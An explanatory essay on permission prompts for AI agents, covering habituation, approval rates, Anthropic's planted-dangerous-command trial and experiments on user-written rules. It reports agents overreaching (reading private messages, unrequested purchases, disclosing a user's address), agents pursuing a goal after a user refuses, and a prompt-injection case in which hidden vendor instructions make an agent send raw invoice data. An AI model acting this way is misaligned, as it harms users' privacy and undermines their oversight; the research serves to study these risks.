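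The decisions were hypothetical, and Wu and colleagues encouraged caution by asking about privacy at the start and attaching a warning to every permission question. Real users don't get this preparation, so they may well share more.

### Predicting what a user would allow

Wu and colleagues then trained a system to predict participants' decisions, so that an assistant could make some of them itself. It combined a person's earlier answers with those of people who had answered similarly. The predictions were correct 85.1% of the time. When the system was limited to its highest-confidence predictions, accuracy rose to 94.4%, but it left the other decisions unpredicted. With no earlier answers from the person, accuracy was 66.9%, and having their answers to one to four requests improved it by 10.8%.

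An accuracy of 85% means that roughly one prediction in seven is wrong, which is tolerable for a film recommendation but much less so for a bank statement. Even a perfect predictor would reproduce people's mistakes. The system learns what people choose, and these people often shared data that the task did not need, so it could permit another unnecessary disclosure because someone had allowed many before.

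The study also covers only one of the four ways a permission can vary. Its questions were about what data an assistant may share, not what else it may do on the user's behalf. An assistant that correctly predicted whether Robb would give buyers his address would still have no basis for predicting whether he would take $10 for the keyboard.

### Why agents are harder than phone apps

A phone permission gives an app access to a resource, such as the camera or the address book. The app's programmers have largely fixed its functions in advance, so they know what it can do with that access, even though the user may not. An AI agent decides what to do after the user has granted permission, based on the user's request and what it encounters while carrying it out. So when the user taps "always allow", even the agent's designer can't list the actions being allowed.

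Phones ask for permission either at installation or during use, and neither method suits AI agents very well. Wu and colleagues argue that asking at installation assumes the software's needs are known beforehand, while asking during use assumes it needs only a few things. An agent may need many pieces of data for one request, and a prompt for each would defeat the purpose of delegating the task. They think asking in advance could still work for connecting an account, where the user is considering a known service.

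Because of this difference, a user has to understand more before giving permission to an agent than to a phone app. Knowing that an app can read her contacts is most of what she needs to decide whether to allow it. To decide whether to let an agent send messages, she also has to predict what it will write, and to whom. With a plain warning in the prompt that replies could include his address, Robb might have refused or used another pickup location, but he still could not have learned from the prompt that Muse would claim he was at home.

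One decision can also cover a great deal in Gemini in Android Studio, Google's agent for people who write Android apps. Google's *Manage agent permissions* explains that granting a high-level permission, such as writing files, automatically authorizes all the related sub-tools. The agent also runs some common commands without asking if the developer has already let it read the files concerned. Google does this so that developers can keep working without redundant prompts, and the arrangement probably makes sense for most of them, but they need to know which tools Google considers related. Phone users had much the same problem with permission groups, except that an agent can also combine the tools in ways that nobody planned. Gemini's users can at least review their permissions in a settings panel, and can separately turn on a sandbox that limits where the agent may write files and which networks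 it may reach.

Users of consumer products have to make similar guesses. In ChatGPT, a user can answer an approval prompt with "Allow low-risk actions". According to OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT*, this approves the current action and future low-risk actions that use the same connected account. The user can see the current action, but she has to guess which later ones OpenAI will consider low-risk. She might consider a reply to a stranger routine, but not if it contains her address. Anthropic's exception for sensitive information in Claude's browser version is more specific, and Robb seems to have expected something similar from Muse.

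### How long a permission lasts

A permission labelled "Always" may not tell users when it ends. The Next Web's *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent* describes Sentinel as using time-limited permissions, but the prompt that Robb saw offered "Allow Always". The published accounts do not reconcile the two. ChatGPT's "Always allow" applies to future actions that the product supports, on eligible personal accounts. If OpenAI added new actions, a permission worded this way could cover them too, without the user doing anything.

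A user's reason for granting a permission can also end before the permission does. Robb wanted help for a day, and the keyboard would eventually have been sold. A standing permission tied to that listing would have ended with the sale, but one tied to Marketplace messages would also apply to the next thing he sold, which might be valuable enough that he would not want strangers to know where he kept it.

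Users can usually withdraw a permission, although Michael and Roesner found no control for withdrawing folder access in Claude Cowork. Meta says that people can change Muse's access or disconnect a service at any time. But withdrawing access affects only what the agent can do from then on. In *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man's house* (Sataua, 2026), Ebrahim Bagheri, a professor at the University of Toronto, says that an agent with access to a credit card can take in the whole transaction history within seconds, and that there is "no taking back" what it has seen. Similarly, a user can stop OpenAI's "dots", which are agents that work continuously in the background, from sharing memory with ChatGPT, but this does not automatically delete the information the dots have already received. The user has to request that separately.

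## What approving an action achieves

When the assistant asks whether it may pay the restaurant's deposit, the user's tap on "allow" gives consent, which makes her responsible for the payment. Her approval can also serve as a check if she looks at the request and notices, say, that the booking is for the wrong Friday. If she taps without looking, she still consents to the payment but misses the mistake.

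In law, consent generally doesn't depend on reading. Click-through agreements, the terms people accept by pressing a button, usually bind people who never read them, according to Plaut and Bartlett's *Blind Consent?* (2012), a psychological study of why people skip them. Meta's first reply to Matt Robb was about this kind of consent, since it said that Muse had asked for permission correctly. But Robb was complaining that nobody had asked him about the buyer's visit while he could still prevent it.

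Companies mostly defend approval prompts as a check on the software's actions. In *Introducing "Approve for me" in Kiro*, a post about Amazon's coding agent, Giri and Raina (2026) write that prompts let users stop an action they didn't expect, but help only "when the decision is real". Prompts keep a user in control only if she reads them, understands them, can judge whether each action is a good idea, and refuses when it isn't. Even if each of these four conditions held 80% of the time, independently of the others, she would stop only about 41% of bad actions.

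### Do people read what they approve?

People seldom read long agreements. Sauro, in *Do Users Read License Agreements?*, examined log data from about 2,500 people installing consumer software, who spent a median of six seconds on the license page. He estimated that no more than 8% read the license in full, assuming that this took at least two minutes. Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2022), in *Older Adults and "the Biggest Lie on the Internet"*, invited 500 people aged 50 or over to join a fictitious social network, and 77.6% agreed to its privacy policy without opening it.

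Accepting a license agreement without reading it is fairly sensible, because the user can't negotiate and has to accept it to get the software. An approval prompt is much shorter, and users can realistically refuse it, but they may still accept it unread out of habit. *Trained to accept?* (Böhme and Köpsell, 2010) tested 12 versions of a consent dialog on 80,000 users of an online privacy tool. The more a dialog looked like a license agreement, the more readily people accepted it blindly. Polite wording and buttons that suggested a free choice made them less likely to consent. Indifference to privacy is an unlikely explanation, since these people had sought out a privacy tool.

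Cookie banners give people daily practice in approving requests. *A history of GDPR cookie banner compliance* (2026) followed 11,364 websites from 2018 to 2024 and found that banners became steadily more common, and that more "reject" buttons appeared from 2022. In an experiment reported in *Dark and Bright Patterns in Cookie Consent Requests* (2025), most participants said they had not read the requests properly, and most agreed to all of them. When the privacy-friendly option was harder to reach, participants unexpectedly felt that they had more control over their data. A design can therefore make people feel more in control while making it harder for them to get what they want. An approval prompt might have a similar effect by giving users a button to press.

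People's answers also depend heavily on the layout. Over four months, Utz and colleagues varied the notices shown to 82,890 visitors to a German shopping site (*(Un)informed Consent*, 2019). When nothing was selected in advance, fewer than 0.1% allowed every use of their data. When the boxes were already ticked, around 30% of visitors on phones and 10% on desktop computers accepted all third parties. Highlighting the "Accept" button on a simple notice raised acceptance on phones from 39.2% to 50.8%. A 2023 study described in *Senseful Consense* (2026) tested a banner that let people accept all cookies, reject all or choose among them. On that banner, 24% accepted everything and 21% rejected everything, so people don't automatically press "accept" when they have alternatives. The rate at which people approve an agent's actions may likewise partly reflect which button stands out.

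There is less evidence about whether people read agents' prompts. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) questioned 16 AI agent users, recruited through university mailing lists and LinkedIn. Only three said they read prompts carefully, and 13 said they used "Always Allow" just to get rid of the prompts. The sample is tiny, but the second answer is worrying because the permission remains in force after the prompt is dismissed.

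### Habituation

Someone who reads the first approval prompt carefully may hardly look at the fiftieth because of habituation, the weakening of a person's response to something they see repeatedly. According to *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018), the brain stores a representation of a warning when it first appears and automatically compares later warnings with it. If a new one looks similar, the person relies on memory and pays less attention to the screen. Because people don't consciously decide to ignore the warning, telling them to concentrate may not help much.

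People habituate to warnings quickly. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues used brain scans to show that activity in visual processing areas dropped sharply the second time people saw a warning and fell further after that. Vance and colleagues scanned the brains of 15 people on five consecutive days while tracking their eyes. On average, a participant's gaze rested on 9.1 places on a warning on the first day and 7.35 on the fifth. Attention only partly recovered overnight.

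According to *Revisiting the Design Agenda for Privacy Notices and Security Warnings* (2023), people who get used to ignoring warnings in one program may also ignore them in a similar one. A new user of an AI assistant could therefore have stopped paying attention to permission requests years earlier, while using other software.

People who look less at a warning may still obey it, so Vance and colleagues also ran a field experiment. For three weeks, 102 students installed and ranked apps on their own phones, using an app store that the researchers had secretly built. The researchers told them never to install an app that requested permission to charge their credit card, delete their photos, record audio at any time or sell their browsing data. Every student passed a quiz on these four permissions before starting.

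Students whose warnings always looked the same refused the forbidden apps 87% of the time at first and 55% at the end. The refusal rate fell less, to 76%, among students whose warnings kept changing in appearance. The students saw fewer than five permission warnings per weekday, while Anthropic says its coding agent can ask developers for dozens or hundreds of decisions a day.

In a survey at the end, the students rated their concern about the four permissions at about 6 out of 7, compared with 2 for harmless ones. They understood the risk but still installed many of the forbidden apps. Inattention is probably not the whole explanation, because a student who had installed one forbidden app without any visible harm had some reason to take the next warning less seriously.

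### Why some browser warnings work

*Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) found that people do not click through every security warning. The study used data on more than 25 million warnings in Firefox and Chrome, all of them full-page warnings that users could bypass. The table gives the share that users clicked through.

| Type of warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware: the site may infect the computer | 7.2% | 23.2% |
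| Phishing: the site may trick people into giving away passwords | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| SSL: the browser cannot confirm the site's identity | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Users usually heeded five of the six kinds of warning. The exception was an SSL warning, and false alarms may be one reason. Nearly all the malware and phishing warnings were correct, but many SSL warnings appeared because the owner of a harmless site had set it up badly. Users who clicked through an SSL warning may have been right to do so.

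Chrome also repeated its SSL warning on every visit, whereas Firefox by default remembered that the user had accepted a site. Akhawe and Felt point out that someone who turns away from one site with a warning but visits another nine times would have a click-through rate of 50% in Firefox and 90% in Chrome, despite making the same choices. Chrome also didn't let users bypass warnings on some important sites, where they might have been more careful, and this could account for up to 15 points of the 37-point gap between the browsers. The Firefox SSL figure comes from people testing an early version of the browser, who may not be typical users.

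Some users also seemed to decide hastily. Of the Chrome users who clicked through an SSL warning, 47% did so within 1.5 seconds, whereas 47% of those who left did so within 3.5 seconds. People clicked through the most common SSL error more often and faster than the rarer ones, which is consistent with habituation. They opened the explanation for only 1.6% of warnings.

An agent's approval prompts resemble Chrome's SSL warnings more than its malware warnings, because they are frequent and mostly concern harmless actions. They may be even less informative. A browser shows a warning when it has detected something suspicious, but an agent may ask for approval just because an action belongs to a category such as sending email, even if nothing about that particular email is a problem.

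### Understanding, judging and refusing

A user who reads a prompt may still not learn what the action will do. Wang and colleagues found that most approval prompts in current products show a raw command on a single line, and that some ask "Allow this action?" without any context. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzed 290 reports of problems with agents and files. In 31 of them, the user had approved an action based on an uninformative prompt. For example, the command "python3 setup.py" looks routine but runs whatever code the file contains, so a developer can understand the command without knowing what she is allowing.

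She would have to open the file to find out, so she can understand the prompt without being able to judge the action. The same can happen when a prompt is in plain language. A request to pay the restaurant a 40-dollar deposit is easy to understand, but the user can't judge it properly unless she also knows whether the assistant chose the right branch and whether she can get the money back. If she has to look all this up, she has done a good part of the job she wanted to delegate.

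The last premise is that the user refuses when she should. The students in the app experiment often did not, even though they knew exactly what to refuse. Refusing may also hold up a task that she wants finished. The research on software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust.

According to the same research, agents are designed to look for another way to finish a task even after a user denies a request. This is useful if she objected only to the method, but if she objected to the goal, she may have to refuse several times or tell the agent to drop it. For example, if a user declines the deposit because she no longer wants to go out, the assistant might look for a restaurant that doesn't require one.

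### What approval rates show

Anthropic reported in August 2026 that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve 97% of permission prompts. Earlier that year it had reported 93%, according to Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion*. Amazon's figure for its own coding agent, Kiro, is nearly identical. In a one-week sample of command-line sessions, Giri and Raina found that Kiro asked for permission before 15.8% of its actions and that users approved 97.1% of those requests. Users therefore rejected roughly one in every 220 actions Kiro tried to take.

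Anthropic says that such a high rate suggests many users are clicking reflexively. They may well be, but the rate alone can't establish that. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests and 30 of them should be refused. A perfect reviewer refuses those 30 and approves 97%. Someone who refuses 30 requests at random also approves 97%, but on average stops only about one of the 30 bad actions.

More generally, let *d* be the share of requests that deserve refusal, *c* the share of those that the user refuses, and *f* the share of harmless requests she refuses by mistake. Then

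refusal rate = *d* × *c* + (1 − *d*) × *f*

The companies have published only the left-hand side, the refusal rate, but the quality of the checking depends on *c*, the share of bad requests that users catch. A refusal rate of 3% sets an upper limit on *c*, because users can't have caught more bad requests than they refused in total. If 10% of requests deserved refusal, users caught at most 30% of them. But if only 1% did, users could have caught them all and also refused some harmless ones.

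A high approval rate doesn't by itself show that a reviewer is tired. When Amazon tried Kiro's automatic review internally, the second model, which can't get tired, let about 97% of the actions it reviewed go ahead without asking the user. It referred about 2% to the user and blocked fewer than 1%.

Approval rates also leave out people who have stopped seeing prompts. Giri and Raina report that 13.4% of Kiro sessions in the sample started with approvals turned off, and Anthropic reports 25% for interactive Claude Code sessions. In 80 of the 290 reports about files, the user had let the agent act without asking. If the least patient users have turned prompts off, those who still see them may be more careful than average.

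Users reject 39% of the whole plans that Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of single actions. A plan explains what the agent intends to do before work starts, so it is easier to assess and easier to change. But like any approval rate, these figures also depend on what users are asked to approve, and plans may deserve rejection more often. A developer may also reject a plan because she prefers another approach, rather than because she sees a danger. Still, the 39% figure is hard to reconcile with the idea that users agree to anything an agent proposes.

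*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to public software projects. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of their reviews to 36.8% in the later half, and comments per review fell by 22% from the first tenth to the last. In the same projects, approval of human-written code fell over the period, so reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

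Yu and colleagues think habituation fits these results better than justified trust, mainly because the reviewers who approved more also commented less. But justified trust could partly explain this too, since a reviewer who finds nothing wrong has less to say. The agents may also have improved, and the researchers did not measure code quality directly. Even in the last tenth of their reviews, people approved only 42.4%, so reviewing finished code is evidently different from answering permission prompts.

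### Anthropic's trial

Measuring how many bad actions people catch requires planting some. Anthropic reported such a trial in August 2026, when it made automatic review the default in Claude Code for several plans. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for what they understood to be a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the command, which did not run either way.

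Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused a command, while automatic review blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands. Anthropic also reported that the review blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, and that testers refused 6 that the review allowed.

Testers refused 143 commands and the review missed 6 of those, so both caught the other 137. Subtracting the 800 that only the review caught from its total of 937 gives the same number. Neither stopped the remaining 110 commands.

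| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic review blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Automatic review allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

For someone who wants both checks, the middle row matters more than the bottom row, which is the usual comparison. Adding the testers to the automatic review would have raised the number of commands caught from 937 to 943, or from 89.0% to 89.6%. If the testers had caught the same share of the 116 commands the review missed as they did overall, they would have caught about 16. They caught 6, perhaps because the commands the review missed were also harder for people to recognize.

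The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The review's performance did not change. Habituation is an obvious explanation for the fall, though testers who got through 50 prompts may also have been the ones who clicked fastest. It doesn't easily explain why the testers refused so few at the start, unless they were already in the habit of approving prompts. Since they approved most dangerous commands even early on, fewer prompts per session would not have been enough to make most of them effective reviewers.

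### Objections to the trial

Anthropic sells the automatic review that came out ahead, and it published the trial to justify a product decision. The programmer Simon Willison agreed on his blog the next day that people can't be expected to review actions reliably if they must click "OK" every few steps. But he pointed out that the review still missed 11% of the commands, and wanted more independent confirmation of a separate claim about resistance to hidden instructions. Anthropic also did not report how many harmless commands the testers or the review refused in the trial, which matters because a reviewer could catch every dangerous command by refusing everything. Even so, only a very large bias could reverse the result, because the testers would have needed to catch more than six times as many commands to match the review.

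The low stakes are a more serious problem. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they would have lost nothing if a file had been deleted, and they may have assumed the study was safe. Older research on browser warnings suggests that this matters. Akhawe and Felt describe a laboratory study of 57 people visiting a bank's website, in which 53% clicked through a warning. Among those who used their own passwords instead of playing a role, only 36% did. In another study, more than 40% of participants said the laboratory setting had influenced them to click through. Real users of Claude Code probably catch more than 13.6% of dangerous commands, but nobody can calculate how many more from these studies.

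Anthropic examined Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, and had a model grade the harm in each. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automatic review. The difference was in the same direction as in the trial, and here the stakes were real. However, users had chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, and the percentages apply only to flagged sessions.

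The students in the app experiment refused far more often than Anthropic's testers, even after three weeks. The students were using their own phones, and they had also learned beforehand which four requests to refuse. The testers had to recognize a dangerous command for themselves while trying to finish a coding task. People seem to be much better at checking when they know what to look for, but the user of an open-ended agent can't list in advance everything that might go wrong.

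The trial also involved only coding. The testers were paid developers, according to Anthropic's chart, and should be better than most people at reading commands. An ordinary user approving an email to Sam has something easier to read than a command and usually knows Sam, so she might catch a wrong recipient that no second model would notice. But she may know less than a developer about what an agent can do with her accounts. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* is more relevant to her because its experiment compared approval prompts with automatic review among people who don't work in software.

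## Choosing between allow, ask and never

Permission menus for agents often offer three choices for each kind of action. The agent may act on its own ("allow"), check with the user each time ("ask"), or be barred from the action ("never"). Claude's Gmail menu labelled these choices "Always allow", "Needs approval" and "Blocked". Since "ask" usually sits between the other two, users can easily take it for the cautious middle option.

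A user who chooses "allow" or "never" decides future cases in advance. If she sets payments to "never" and the software enforces this, the assistant cannot pay the deposit for the dinner with Sam, however sensible the payment looks on the day. If she chooses "ask", the assistant has to wait for her to decide each case when it comes up.

Her protection therefore depends on how she answers later. Suppose that a share *n* of the unwanted actions fall under "never" and a share *k* under "ask", and that she refuses a share *r* of the prompts about unwanted actions. Then

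share of unwanted actions blocked = *n* + *k* × *r*

A user who sets everything to "ask" is as well protected as she would be with "never" if she refuses every unwanted action, but no better protected than with "allow" if she refuses none.

### Why "ask" is attractive

People have good reason to put off these decisions, because their answers depend on the details. *PrivacySIM* (2026) points out that people in the survey by Wu and colleagues would share something like their location with one app but not with another. The answers in that survey also recorded which way people were leaning, which a menu with a single "ask" option does not do.

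Some people may choose "ask" mainly because they want to stay involved. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, people who were open to using AI for a task described how they wanted it to work. They asked for help, suggestions or collaboration in about 66% of their answers, but explicitly reserved the right to review, choose or override in only 8.8%.

An approval prompt is a poor substitute for consulting people about choices along the way. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people supervised agents that operate websites. OpenAI's Operator asked for their approval before sensitive actions such as placing an order, but they were frustrated when it chose among several valid options without consulting them.

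### An experiment outside the software industry

In August 2026, Ting Yan tested the effect of letting ordinary users write their own rules. For *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan recruited US residents online, excluded anyone working in the software industry, and analyzed results from 113 people. Participants supervised a simulated assistant through a day of travel that included sorting email in the morning, a trip to the airport, and follow-up in the evening.

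The assistant attempted 18 actions. The day's tasks required 11 of them, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 lounge pass nobody had requested. Participants saw a plain description of each action, including any amount or recipient, but no label showing which actions were overreach.

Yan compared three designs. With per-action approval, participants allowed or denied each of the 18 actions. With automatic review, a model had screened the actions beforehand, letting eight run and referring ten to the participant, including all seven overreach actions. In the own-rules design, participants first chose "Do it automatically", "Ask me first" or "Never" for four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. The page explained what each choice would do and preselected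 nothing. Five harmless actions, such as looking up the travel time to the airport, fell outside the categories and ran automatically.

| | Per-action approval | Automatic review | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Approval prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Overreach actions that went ahead | 40.3% | 46.1% | 60.4% |
| Average time spent on permissions, including setup | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

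After statistical adjustment, the rules participants wrote themselves blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than per-action approval (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1), so about 1.4 more unrequested actions per person went through. These rules also blocked 14.5 points less than automatic review, but that difference was no longer statistically reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Participants in all three groups let the assistant complete nearly all the required actions. Writing rules meant fewer prompts, but it did not reliably save time over such a short day.

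Of the 140 rules participants wrote, 114 were "ask", 16 were "never" and 10 were "allow". Sixteen of the 35 people chose "ask" for all four categories, so they went through the setup without deciding anything in advance.

### Reading private messages

In the evening, the assistant requested access to the user's private messages, which no task required. With per-action approval, 12 of 34 participants (35.3%) approved the request. With automatic review, the model referred the request to all 44 participants, and 19 (43.2%) approved it.

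Of the 35 people with their own rules, ten had set private information to "never", so the software blocked the request without showing it to them. Two had chosen "allow", and the assistant read their messages without asking. The other 23 had chosen "ask", and 17 of them (73.9%) approved the request. In total, the assistant read the messages of 19 of the 35 people (54.3%).

The table shows the share of prompts that participants approved, and its last column covers only people whose rule was "ask". Because the groups were small, a 19-point gap between own rules and per-action approval on a single action could be due to chance, but the approval rate was highest under own rules for all seven overreach actions.

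| Overreach action | Per-action approval | Automatic review | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88.2% | 84.1% | 100.0% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35.3% | 50.0% | 61.3% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35.3% | 36.4% | 58.6% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35.3% | 40.9% | 65.2% |
| Post publicly that the user is traveling | 20.6% | 29.5% | 48.4% |
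| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32.4% | 38.6% | 61.3% |
| Read private messages | 35.3% | 43.2% | 73.9% |
| All seven | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

Almost everyone was willing to let the assistant call the airport, which suggests that "overreach" here does not always mean something the user would object to. Yan defined overreach relative to the assigned task, and a person who sees the price of travel insurance and says yes has arguably extended that task. But the airport call does not explain the difference between the groups, because the per-action approval group approved 32% of the other overreach prompts and the own-rules group approved 61%.

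### Testing the explanation

The 66.8% and 40.3% approval rates are not directly comparable. People who had chosen "never" got no prompt, so the 66.8% may leave out the most cautious answers. Counting every overreach action avoids this problem. The 35 participants each faced seven, or 245 in all. Their "never" rules blocked 31, their "allow" rules let 15 run, and their "ask" rules produced 199 prompts. Participants approved 133 of those prompts, so 148 of the 245 actions (60.4%) went ahead.

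A rough calculation shows that the missing answers cannot account for this group's 66.8% approval rate for prompts. If its members had been as willing to approve as the per-action group, they would have approved about 99 of the 245 actions. Even if all 99 had been among the 199 that produced prompts, the approval rate for those prompts would have been only 50%.

"Never" rules blocked 12.7% of the overreach. "Ask" rules covered another 81.2%, and participants refused 33.2% of those prompts, which brought the total blocked to 39.6%. If they had refused as often as the per-action group did, the same rules would have blocked about 61%. Protection was weaker mostly because participants refused fewer prompts, since the rules let only 15 actions run without a prompt.

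It is unclear why the people who wrote rules approved so much, because Yan did not ask participants for their reasons. Habituation within the session is an unlikely cause, since the per-action group saw the most prompts but approved the smallest share of the overreach. Perhaps people who had written rules felt they had already done the careful part. The groups also differed in when they made decisions and how many they made, so the experiment compares whole designs and cannot show that writing rules caused the extra approvals.

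"Ask me first" did exactly what participants had read it would do, so any mistake they made was probably about how they would answer later. Before the simulated day, all participants said how they would want an assistant to handle eight situations. In 56 cases, someone answered "never" to a situation like one of the overreach actions but then had an "ask" rule that covered the action. They approved 24 of the 56 when prompted. They may have had good reasons to change their minds, but a person who counts on refusing something later may well approve it instead.

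Choosing "ask" was still often sensible. Three of the four categories mixed required and unrequested actions, so neither "allow" nor "never" would have suited a whole category. "Never" rules blocked 11 required actions along with the 31 overreach actions. For private information, however, "never" would have stopped two unrequested actions and nothing useful. Yet 23 people chose "ask" for it and only ten chose "never". They could not have known in advance what would happen that day, and a real user who forbids access to her messages might stop the assistant from looking for Sam's message.

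But mixed categories do not fully explain the reluctance to commit. In 22 cases, a participant had answered "never" to both of the earlier questions about a category, or "do it automatically" to both. The participant then chose the matching rule in only 11 of those cases.

### How far the result goes

Yan first assigned people to the three designs at random, then recruited more people for the own-rules group alone. This could have biased the comparison if the later recruits differed from the earlier ones. Among the first 100 submissions, before the extra recruitment, own rules blocked 25.0 points less overreach than per-action approval. So the result does not depend on the later recruits, although the own-rules group in that sample had only 16 people.

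The low stakes are harder to correct for. Participants spent about 11 minutes on the study, and the assistant had no access to their real messages or money. People would probably refuse more if it did, but they might do so under all three designs, leaving the difference between the designs unchanged. A longer trial could also change the result in either direction, since people might tighten a rule after a bad experience or loosen it because they were tired of prompts.

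The four categories were also broad. Someone who would let an assistant message her roommate but not post in public could express this only by choosing "ask". Narrower rules might have led people to choose "allow" or "never" more often. The automatic review was also unusually good, since it referred every overreach action to the user. A model that missed some, as Anthropic's does, would have let them run without the user seeing them.

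### What the prompt tells the user

How well "ask" protects users also depends on what the prompt shows. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) studies actions that look harmless on their own. In its main example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals of some invoices. Hidden instructions in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice data into a file called report.csv and ask to send that file to the auditor. The user has approved the recipient and the file name looks ordinary, so nothing in the request reveals that the file contains the raw data.

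The researchers recruited 80 volunteers through social media and gave each person one of four kinds of prompt. Each person made 12 decisions, half about unsafe requests. With a short description of the action, people approved 55.0% of the unsafe requests. Adding the exact details lowered this to 43.3%, and adding the user's original instructions and a full log of earlier steps lowered it to 32.5%. People approved 24.2% with the fourth prompt, which gave the same facts as the log but also stated their combined effect, for example that the attachment contained raw invoice data.

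Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Whether stating the combined effect helped further was uncertain, since the 95% interval for the difference ran from 19.7 points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 points more. The median decision time rose from 16 seconds with the short description to 33 seconds with the combined effect, and approval of legitimate requests fell from 91.7% to 85.8%. Users are unlikely to spend half a minute on each of dozens of prompts a day, so an agent that gives more detail in each prompt probably has to interrupt them less often.

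### Asking only some of the time

An agent could ask less often by choosing good moments to check in. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, compared checks during a task with a single check at the end. They first watched eight people use commercial agents. When a result was wrong, people usually searched the agent's record from the start for the first mistake, corrected it and waited for the agent to redo the rest. Seven of the eight disliked checking only at the end, but one said that if every step needed checking, "I'd rather do it myself."

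Zhou and colleagues then built a model that places checks so as to save the user time. For a stretch of work between two checks, the expected time is roughly

time to check + chance of a mistake × (time to find it + time to redo the work after it)

Frequent checks take time even when nothing is wrong, but rare checks make mistakes harder to fix. In one study's shopping task, the agent had an 87.5% chance of getting each of eight steps right, so it would complete all eight correctly only about 34% of the time. The study's model therefore places more checks where an agent is less reliable.

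In one study of checks during a task, 48 people from a university supervised a simulated agent as it shopped, edited images and played a cooking game. These checks cut the average time from 265 to 229 seconds (13.54%), and 81% of participants preferred them. The checks cut the time by about 29% when the agent made a mistake early in the task, but saved almost no time when the mistake came in the middle and made the task 4.5% slower when it came late.

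This evidence concerns catching errors in work the user requested, and it may not apply to overreach. Six of each participant's seven trials contained a mistake, so people had good reason to look closely, whereas most real approval prompts concern harmless actions. The model also includes only time, which is a reasonable measure for a shopping cart that takes a minute to redo but not for a message sent to the wrong person, which can't be retrieved.

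Users may not know which tasks need checks. Participants in the study by Zhou and colleagues wanted more checks on elaborate tasks such as planning a trip and fewer on filling a shopping cart, even though agents often fail at it. A user who sets "ask" for the tasks that seem important could miss the ones the agent is likely to get wrong.

### Feeling in control

After the simulated day, Yan's participants rated how much they felt in control. Ratings were high under all three designs and did not differ reliably, although the own-rules group had let through far more overreach. That group's high ratings are understandable because its members had personally approved nine-tenths of that overreach, so they were in control in the sense that they made the decisions, even though they did not prevent much.

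An agent that asks for approval less often can make people feel more in control. In *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), 450 US adults used an agent that wrote messages for them in a simulated group chat with colleagues or relatives. Participants supplied real personal information, including three things they did not want the others in the chat to know. One version of the agent asked before sending every message, another asked only when a second model detected sensitive content, and a third never asked.

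The researchers also varied how much of the information the agent could use. When it could use everything, people whose agent asked selectively trusted it more than those whose agent always asked, and they felt more in control by about half a point on a five-point scale. But when the agent had no access to their secrets, 86% of those who approved every message felt in control.

For each of the 150 people whose agent could use everything, the agent wrote at least one message containing something that person wanted to keep private. Afterwards, 68% of those whose agent asked selectively said its messages had contained sensitive information, compared with 62% of those whose agent always asked and 58% of those whose agent never asked. Zhang and colleagues conclude that selective asking helps people notice leaks. But with 50 people in each group, the difference between 68% and 62% is only three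 people.

Participants' responses to the leaks, however, slightly favored the agent that always asked. Of the 31 people who noticed a leak with that agent, 30 removed at least one sensitive item, compared with 28 of the 34 who noticed one with the selective agent. The number of people who kept something private was therefore about the same in both groups. Selective asking may still be the better design, because it achieved this with fewer interruptions.

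A selective agent depends on the model that decides when to ask. Across the study, that model wrongly flagged only three messages but missed 61 that contained sensitive information, or about one in six. The selective agent sent such messages without asking. Zhang and colleagues replaced participants who had experienced a miss and never received a correct warning, but users of a real product could have that experience. When a selective agent sends a message without asking, its user cannot tell whether the message was harmless or the model missed something.

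## Knowing which mode is on

A user may think her assistant is in one mode when it is in another. If it then sends a message without asking, she may assume that the message was harmless. Much of the research on this kind of mode confusion comes from aviation, where such mistakes have contributed to fatal crashes.

### Three mistakes about modes

In *Categorization of Action Slips*, Norman (1981) examined roughly 1,000 slips, which are actions that people did not intend. He called one group mode errors, in which a person misjudges the situation and does something that would have been right if they had judged it correctly. The name comes from early text editors, which had one mode for typing text and another for giving commands. In one experimental editor, typing "edit" in command mode would delete the whole manuscript and then make the deletion impossible to undo. People also make mode errors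 without computers, and Norman cites someone who picked up a ringing office phone and bellowed "Come in" at it.

*Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises* (Rushby, 2002) defines an automation surprise as a case where a system behaves differently from what its operator's mental model predicts. Mode confusion occurs when the system is in a different mode from the one the operator assumes. It is a common cause of automation surprises, but a confused user may go weeks without one if nothing happens that the two modes would handle differently.

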